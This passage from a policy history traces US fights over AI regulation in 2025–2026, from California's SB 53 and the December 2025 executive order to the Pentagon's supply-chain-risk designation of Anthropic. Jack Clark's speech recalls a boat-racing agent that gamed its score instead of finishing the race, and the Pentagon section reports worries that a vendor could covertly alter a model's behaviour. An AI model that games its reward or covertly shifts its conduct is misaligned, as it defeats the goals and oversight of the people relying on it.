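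Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, three weeks before Newsom signed it, and was the only major AI company to do so. Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer a federal law to "a patchwork of state regulations", but that powerful AI would advance whether or not Washington acted. It contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Wiener said he would prefer federal regulation too but was "not holding my breath for that", according to *Anthropic backs California bill that would mandate AI transparency measures*. OpenAI opposed state-by-state regulation and said after the bill passed that it could "live with it".

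### OpenAI's subpoenas

On October 10, Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate supporters of SB 53. Encode, which had three staff, had helped draft the bill and had publicly opposed OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI had served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally in early August. In a post that thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to his door while he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. He had kept quiet until Newsom signed the bill to avoid distracting from it.

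Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company to stop the same restructuring. In the subpoena, OpenAI asked who funded Encode and about its contact with Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to The Decoder, Calvin answered that Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode and had nothing to do with SB 53. Calvin also alleged that OpenAI had written to Newsom asking him to exempt companies that cooperate with federal testing, which Calvin said would have gutted the bill.

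The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, also received subpoenas. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Instead, he said, OpenAI had in effect demanded the names of everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring, including reporters, congressional staff and ordinary citizens (Fortune, 2025).

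Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied any intimidation and said there was "quite a lot more to the story". He called the subpoenas a routine part of the Musk case and said that Encode had supported Musk's side in court without being fully open about its funding. This reasonably explains the questions about Musk, since the other side in a lawsuit may well want to know who funds an organization that intervenes.

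According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, the subpoena also demanded all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53 or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI". A suspicion that Musk was secretly behind the bill would not explain this request, because OpenAI could have asked only for communications that involved him. Its lawyers may just have asked for as much as they could, as lawyers often do. Either way, the subpoena put pressure on a tiny organization while the bill was still before the legislature. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars.

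The episode is also evidence against the idea that the AI safety movement works for the leading AI companies. Sam Altman had asked Congress for licensing in 2023, but two years later his company, OpenAI, was opposing a disclosure law and demanding correspondence from the law's sponsor.

### Jack Clark's essay and the reply from the White House

On October 13, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

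Clark gave two main reasons for his fear. One was that AI systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend. In 2016, when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, they wrote about an AI agent that was learning to play a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle through the same targets, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Clark thought that training a chatbot to be helpful involved the same unsolved problem. The other reason was that AI had begun to write some of the code used to build its successors. He admitted that no system yet thought independently about how it wanted to be designed, but he could not rule out that one would.

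His policy proposals were mild by comparison. He wanted companies to listen more to unions, religious leaders and the public, and he wanted people to "force us" to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. But he expected some kind of crisis, and his remark that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" was bound to make opponents suspicious. He also complained that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI was only a tool. He did not name them, but investors had launched the super PAC Leading the Future that August.

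Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had worked on the Action Plan, shared one of Sacks's posts and extended the criticism to an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through its influence in California. He also said that effective altruists were traditional allies of the left and were angry about losing influence.

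Clark called the attack "perplexing". In comments collected in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He compared the law to labels on food and medicine, and argued that modest rules now could prevent the kind of harsh reaction that had held back nuclear power.

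Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, then called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He put Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in the same group, and said some other labs were clearly disregarding safety. According to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025), Sacks answered that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk endorsed Sacks in one word. Both Hoffman and Musk had a stake in the dispute, since Hoffman's venture firm had invested in Anthropic and Musk ran xAI, a competitor.

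On October 21, Amodei (2025) answered Sacks without naming him in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He listed Anthropic's work with the administration, including a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, and quoted Vance with approval. On the moratorium, he said Anthropic had objected to a single provision because it blocked the states "without offering a federal alternative". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* mocked the statement for having to insist on things that any American chief executive would be expected to believe.

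### Was Anthropic seeking regulatory capture?

Sacks's post made an accusation about Anthropic's motives and two factual claims: that the company had caused the wave of state laws and that those laws hurt startups.

Anthropic can't have been principally responsible for the wave, since very little of it concerned frontier models. Anthropic did not sponsor even SB 53, and endorsed it only in the bill's last days before the legislature. It did have some influence on the text. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption for companies with revenue under $500 million.

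That exemption is the biggest problem for the White House's argument that Anthropic was using regulatory capture to crush startups, because SB 53 places most of its costs on large firms. Anthropic, whose revenue had reached an annual rate of $7 billion, would have to comply, while a startup with $400 million in revenue would not have to publish a safety plan. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other business groups objected to the exemption. They told the committee that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", because a small company could build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

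Anthropic also had a commercial reason not to hurt startups, since it counted tens of thousands of them as customers. "Damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us", Amodei wrote. But this reason applies only to startups that build on Anthropic's models. Those that train their own are competitors, and Anthropic could want fewer of them while still wanting startups as customers.

Anthropic's stated preference for a federal standard doesn't help its case much either. A large company usually prefers one national rule to 50 local ones, and a federal law can protect incumbents at least as well as a state law can. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is better evidence in its favor. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all complained about state rules, and a company that only wanted lower costs would have joined them. Amodei had called the moratorium "too blunt" that summer, according to Quartz's *Tensions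 are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. He was willing to annoy an administration that was also his customer. But a company that wanted state laws to hamper its competitors would also have opposed the moratorium.

Anthropic did stand to gain something from SB 53. It already published a safety plan and detailed reports on its models, so it would have to change very little, while competitors that published less would have to catch up. In its endorsement, Anthropic worried that without the law, AI companies would face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure "in order to compete", and it wanted "a level playing field". This was partly self-interested, but the competitors were companies like Google, OpenAI and Meta. The gain was also small, because the maximum fine was $1 million, an amount Anthropic was earning every 75 minutes.

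Export controls would have been a better example for Sacks. Anthropic wanted the government to keep advanced chips out of China, which would weaken its Chinese competitors, some of which competed by giving their models away. Amodei presented this as a matter of national security, and Anthropic could have supported the controls for both reasons. He pointed out that the company had given up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

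The more serious worry for investors was that stricter rules might follow SB 53. In the law, the legislature found that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The California Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the law's thresholds. Anthropic called the law a foundation to "build upon", and wanted more detailed disclosures and regulators with the power to update the rules. The worry therefore had some basis, although only the legislature can change who the law covers.

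On the charge of fear-mongering, some of Clark's language went further than his evidence. He compared an AI model to a pile of clothes beginning to move and wrote, "I am sure it is coming to life". But he and Amodei had published their worries about misdirected goals in 2016, years before they founded Anthropic, so they did not invent those worries in 2025 to win support for a law. He was also speaking to an audience that largely shared his views, so the speech was an unlikely way to start a scare.

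Critics can now also cite Anthropic's announcement that it was hiring Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had led Newsom's working group with Li and a Berkeley dean, as its first chief global affairs officer. The hire looks bad, as such moves usually do, but the group he helped lead had argued against the kind of revenue threshold that Anthropic proposed and got.

Sacks's charge was therefore mostly wrong about SB 53, but it matters for the backlash thesis. Supporters of the moratorium had hardly mentioned the safety advocates during that fight, but two weeks after the advocates' first big win in a statehouse, two White House officials were blaming them by name. Krishnan's complaint about influence in one state is close to what we would expect an opponent to say if the thesis were right.

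The administration also had other grievances against Anthropic. Amodei had once compared Trump to a "feudal warlord", had criticized the administration's policy on chip exports, and did not attend Trump's dinner for technology executives in September. Anthropic had also reportedly refused requests from federal law enforcement to use its AI for domestic surveillance. Lee (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the White House's frustration had been building for months. These grievances might have led any administration to quarrel with Anthropic, whatever its views on the risk of extinction from AI.

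Sacks denied targeting the company. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use, and said Anthropic had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that Amodei went to Washington on December 4 to repair relations with officials and senators. The effort did not work for long, and in 2026 the federal government moved from criticizing Anthropic to acting against it.

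## The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

While David Sacks and Anthropic argued in public, House Republicans looked for another bill that could include preemption. They settled on the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress passes it every year and members often attach unrelated measures to it. In mid-November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were considering it. Trump then urged Congress to put a single federal AI standard in the defense bill or pass one separately. Unlike the summer's tax package, the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass it alone.

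A draft executive order leaked the same week. It contained most of what Trump later signed, including plans to create a team of federal lawyers to sue states and a threat to withhold their broadband money. It also called SB 53, California's new law on frontier models, a burdensome reporting law based on speculation about catastrophe, and blamed state laws on people who used fear to achieve regulatory capture. Sacks had made nearly the same accusation against Anthropic a month earlier.

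Many Republicans disliked both plans. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called preemption a subsidy to big technology companies, and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas wanted states to remain free to protect children. Senator Josh Hawley opposed the attempt, as he had the moratorium. In late November, 36 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to leave state AI laws alone. Scalise conceded in early December that the defense bill was not the right place for preemption, and the final text omitted it. That left Trump to act without Congress, although DeSantis pointed out that an executive order can't preempt a state law.

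### What Trump ordered

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, with Sacks, Senator Ted Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick beside him. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he complains that 50 different sets of state rules are hard to follow, especially for startups; that some state laws force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models; and that some states regulate beyond their borders. The only law he singles out is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. The final order omits the draft's attack on SB 53 and the accusation about fear and regulatory capture.

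This change shows why it is hard to infer motives from official documents. The draft suggests that someone in the White House blamed safety advocates for state laws. In the signed order, the administration argued instead about startups and diversity policies, perhaps because it thought those arguments would be more popular with Republicans. The signed text alone gives readers no reason to think that safety advocates were involved.

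The order set federal officials seven main tasks.

| Who had to act | Task | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | No sign of publication |
| Commerce's telecommunications agency | Deny listed states some leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Guidance still missing on September 30 |
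| All agencies | Decide whether to put similar conditions on discretionary grants | None | No known case of a state losing money |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | No known proceeding |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | Proposed statement on July 1 |
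| Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser | Recommend a preemption law to Congress | None | Framework published on March 20 |

Much of this depended on the Commerce Department's list. Only states with laws on the list would lose broadband money, and the FCC's 90 days would start when Commerce published it. The department doesn't appear to have published it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), from late November, reviews the year's federal moves, including the order, the framework and the FTC's proposal, but doesn't mention a list.

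Commerce received written suggestions for the list from two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York. According to a release from Evans, states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, almost 50% more than the year before. Publishing the list would have forced the administration to decide whether to threaten Republican states along with Democratic ones, which may help explain the delay.

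The order also has exemptions, which the leaked draft lacked. Sacks and Kratsios could not recommend preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on the state's own purchase and use of AI, or on data centers and other computing infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. These were clearly concessions to the governors and child-safety groups who had helped defeat the moratorium. But the exemptions limit only what the two advisers could propose to Congress, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, or Commerce from listing one. However, the White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

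### Colorado's AI Act

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's SB 24-205 in May 2024 despite having doubts about it. The law covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, important decisions about people, such as whether they got a job, a loan, an apartment, insurance or medical care. It required developers of these systems and the companies using them to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait.

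A company using such a system also had to assess its effects, tell people about it, explain unfavorable decisions and offer a way to appeal. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

The dispute was mainly over the word "impact". Suppose a bank's software never sees an applicant's sex but gives a lot of weight to unbroken employment. It approves 60% of men and 45% of women, because more women have taken time off to raise children. The software has a different impact on women even though the bank didn't intend one. If unbroken employment does predict repayment, reducing the gap might mean using a less accurate score. In the order, Trump wrote that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results".

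This can happen, but a credit score is a prediction with errors in it, not a statement of fact, and a bank can sometimes find another model that is about as accurate and has a smaller gap. Colorado's law also required only reasonable care and covered only unlawful discrimination. A cautious company might still have adjusted its scores more than the law required, so the complaint had some basis, but it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The law addressed the kind of harm that critics on the left had accused safety advocates of neglecting.

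Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026, according to a client note from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Later that month the Justice Department moved to join the case. It argued that Colorado was violating the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities by race and sex, and by excusing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Sacks wrote that nobody should require models to change truthful output to satisfy diversity policies, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law firm Proskauer thought the department's move was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

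No court decided the question. On May 14, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said it "removes many important safety and testing requirements". The administration can reasonably count this as a gain, but it can't take all the credit, because Colorado politicians had already delayed the law and were trying to amend it before xAI sued. The lawsuit probably gave them another reason to hurry.

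### The case for suing the states

An executive order is an instruction to federal employees, so it can't preempt state law by itself. Congress's 1978 law deregulating the airlines barred states from regulating fares, routes or services. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts that law with Trump's attempt to get the same uniformity through lawsuits and executive coordination. A state AI law stays in force until a court blocks it, and a judge will not block it merely because it fails the order's "minimally burdensome" standard.

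Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wrote four days after the signing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He was right, but the government may still ask a court to strike down a state law that violates the Constitution. Arnold and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expected the task force to rely on two grounds named in the order, interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations. It could also use any other argument the Justice Department devised.

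The commerce argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over trade between states. Under it, a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. The doctrine fits Trump's complaint that some states regulate beyond their borders, a complaint that supporters of the moratorium had also made.

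It is difficult to challenge a state law over its effects in other states, because many ordinary state laws have such effects. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. The justices refused to treat a law as invalid just because it changed how people outside the state did business. SB 53 also applies equally to developers inside and outside California, and those with the heaviest duties are mostly Californian. A challenger would have to show that publishing a safety plan is an excessive burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, which seems unlikely.

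The First Amendment is a bigger threat to frontier safety laws. It limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that its account of a model's catastrophic risks is also an opinion on a contested subject. California could answer that test results and incident reports are facts about a product, which states may often require sellers to disclose, and that SB 53 lets each developer write its own plan. The outcome would probably depend on which disclosures the court was considering.

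In the order, Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel disclosure in ways that violate the First Amendment. This instruction could easily cover frontier AI laws such as SB 53, even though the order doesn't name it.

Besides backing xAI's Colorado lawsuit, the Justice Department in August 2026 supported the company's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", which means making fake nude images of people from ordinary photographs. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. Backing the Minnesota lawsuit was an odd choice for an administration that had promised to leave consumer protection and child safety to the states. As of late November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC had obtained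 a ruling on its theory of preemption.

By November 2026, the Justice Department had also created a task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### Broadband money

The order's spending threat resembled the moratorium that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove in July. Both involved the $42 billion broadband program, BEAD, but the order's threat covered only the money left over for purposes other than building networks, such as training people to use the internet or helping them afford it. States with laws on Commerce's list would be ineligible for that money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". About $21 billion remained after the first round of proposals, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). If all of that were available for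 other purposes and divided evenly, each state would have about $420 million at stake. Under Cruz's reading of his own June 2025 proposal, the figure was $10 million per state.

Congress may attach conditions to federal grants if it states them clearly, relates them to the program's purpose and does not coerce the states. An agency can add its own conditions only with authority from Congress. The 2021 law that created BEAD does not mention AI regulation, and Congress had recently considered such a condition but left it out. Courts give limited weight to failed proposals, so that omission does not settle the legal question, but it would make the condition harder for the government to defend.

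The administration's best reply is that the BEAD law gives Commerce some discretion over how states use leftover funds. Trump also told the department to explain how "a fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens broadband projects, which looks like an attempt to supply the connection a court would want to see. The connection is weak, because a rule about discrimination in lending software does not make it harder to lay cable.

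No court has had to consider this, because the government never withheld money under the AI condition. The agency that runs BEAD opened a new construction round in September 2026 and left other uses to later guidance. At the end of that month, a bipartisan group of senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, was still asking for that guidance (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). States with no AI laws were also waiting for the money.

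A dispute over internet rules shows that such conditions can still put real pressure on a state. California had until November 1, 2026 to accept a $1.42 billion BEAD construction grant whose terms would stop it from enforcing its own internet regulations for 14 years, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state took the money but disputed the terms, and still wanted to enforce net neutrality, which stops internet providers from favoring some traffic, and its rules on which carriers must offer service to everyone. If California would not turn down the grant to protect those rules, a poorer state might well repeal an AI law for a few hundred million dollars.

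### The two commissions

The FCC had the same problem as under the AI Action Plan, because it regulates communications, not AI models. The order only required it to open a proceeding and decide whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard. Such a standard would be the most direct replacement for SB 53, and could have pleased some safety advocates if it had been strict enough, but the FCC does not seem to have started work on one.

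On July 1, 2026, about four months late, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the theory is that a company might deceive its customers if it distorts an AI system's answers to serve an undisclosed aim, such as an ideological one, when the customers expect the system to serve their own aims. Under this theory, if a state law requires the distortion, federal law prevails because the company can't obey both the state and the FTC. The FTC said in its announcement that a law like Colorado's, whose replacement Polis had signed seven weeks earlier, is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

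This theory has a gap. A company that adjusts its model to comply with a state discrimination law could disclose the adjustment to its customers and so obey both laws. The FTC would then have to show that the adjustment still deceived people, or that it was unfair for some other reason.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the FTC would be judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, which the First Amendment forbids. EFF (2026) added that the proposed disclaimers would make this problem worse and that vague wording would let officials pressure developers informally. EPIC (2026) told the FTC that complying with consumer protection laws is not deceptive and that the agency has no authority to preempt them.

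A policy statement does not bind courts, but it describes how the agency intends to enforce a statute, which may concern companies' lawyers. It would be of little use against frontier safety laws, because companies can meet a duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident without changing any of their models' answers.

### New York and Illinois

About a week after Trump signed the order, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models that the legislature had passed in June. The original version, which was closer to SB 1047, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. The final law requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report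 serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York has already opened registration for these companies, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

New York's changes came from pressure by Governor Hochul and the industry, not from the order, since lawmakers had agreed to them within days of the order's signing. Hochul still signed the bill, so the threat of lawsuits and lost grants did not stop a large Democratic state from regulating frontier developers.

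Illinois went further with SB 315, which combines similar duties with annual independent audits of whether a developer is following its own policies. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic state senator who sponsored it, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The bill passed almost unanimously, with support from nearly all of the legislature's Republicans. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). No other state had required such audits, and Scott Wiener had removed them from SB 53 to get it passed.

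The audits make it easier to tell whether a company is keeping its promises, but the company still writes them, as it does under SB 53. An auditor could therefore report that a developer had perfectly followed a poor safety plan. Letting developers choose and pay their auditors would also create a conflict of interest, since an auditor who finds too many problems may not get hired again. At a panel in Washington on December 1, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His demand is fair because tests for dangerous abilities remain much less settled than accounting rules.

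Schruers's association represents large technology companies and wants one national standard. On the same panel, he repeated the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. That complaint is not very convincing for frontier safety, because the states had largely copied one another and exempted small companies from the main duties. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the conservative think tank AEI, finds that California, New York and Illinois all built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer will have to meet different deadlines and file different forms, but it can probably write one safety framework for all three states.

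### Whether the order deterred other states

The order did not stop the growth of state AI regulation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that by June 2026, legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and that Republicans had sponsored some of them. The industry association's annual survey, announced in December in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), also found interest from both parties. But lawmakers were writing narrower bills than before, often about chatbots and children.

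The threat may have kept some states from acting. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by about mid-2026, and suggested that the federal campaign had limited the number of states regulating AI without greatly reducing the number of laws. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the order, because governors had vetoed or weakened broad AI bills before December 2025, and legislators who drop a bill rarely attribute the decision to a federal lawsuit.

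The clearest case of deterrence is in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have made AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclosed problems. The White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed the bill and considered it unfixable, and Fiefia withdrew it in early 2026. To stop the bill, the White House needed only to tell Republican legislators what a Republican president wanted, without relying on a court, a list of onerous laws or a grant condition. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

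Utah's bill is also better evidence for the backlash thesis than the signed order. Its main duties closely resembled SB 53's, and the White House opposed it even though a Republican had written it. The administration may have objected to any new state AI law, but the Utah case shows that it was willing to fight the kind of law safety advocates wanted as well as laws like Colorado's.

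## Federal action against Anthropic and the campaign against effective altruism in 2026

In early 2026, while the White House was trying to stop Utah's safety bill, the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department labeled it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blamed effective altruism when he announced the penalty, more than six months before the movement became a regular target of the administration.

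### The contract dispute

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

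In fall 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic kept its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons but gave up most of the others, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

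Hegseth answered that the military should decide how to use what it buys, within the law. On January 9 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The demand is reasonable, because commanders can't easily plan around a supplier's moral objections, and voters can punish a president for misusing AI but have no such power over Amodei. But a promise to obey the law offers little protection where the law is out of date, as Anthropic argued about surveillance.

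The two men met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no other supplier had raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government could not do without it. The Defense Production Act was also the legal basis for President Biden's reporting rule.

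Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he described the threatened label as "reserved for US adversaries, never before applied to an American company".

The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism". He also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

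The formal letter, which Anthropic received on March 4, was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He also apologized for the tone of a leaked message to staff, in which he had called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said that the department disfavored Anthropic partly because the company supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump.

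### The department's security case

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that the military would have to rely on "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war.

The government did not support much of this in court. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model that it has already delivered to the department's systems, and the department tests each new version before using it. The government presented no evidence to the contrary and eventually told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern". It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into the next version. Nobody can entirely rule this out, because training can affect a model in ways that tests miss. But the government conceded that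 Claude posed no more of this risk than any other company's model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted.

Michael gave two main examples of why he had lost that trust. He said at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, an officer might have had to call Anthropic during an attack, which is a serious objection to the contract.

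He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about its use of Claude in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

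Either example could justify choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but neither explains why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military. Michael's conduct is also hard to reconcile with his memo. On March 4, two days after he wrote it, he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

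### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement provision from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
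| Main reason for the designation, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Decision | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2 to 1, September 25 |

Lin had already temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called her August ruling a major legal victory for the company. Less than a month later, in the Washington case, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the decision let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work.

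Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" required deliberate subversion and deception, because it appeared in the law alongside words like "sabotage". She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her reading seems the stronger one, because if a supplier can become a security risk by openly stating what its product may not do, the department can threaten almost any contractor that negotiates.

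Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's interpretation of the older law, so the two rulings are compatible on that point. The courts disagreed about why the department acted. Lin found "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". She noted that officials had recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and that Trump and Hegseth had attacked its ideology. The appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy but found no causal link between that advocacy and the designation under the 2018 law.

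Both accounts have some merit. Two days before Amodei's public statement, Hegseth threatened to impose the penalty if Anthropic refused the contract term, so the refusal probably triggered it. But the refusal does not explain the insults or the attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Those look like punishment for embarrassing the administration.

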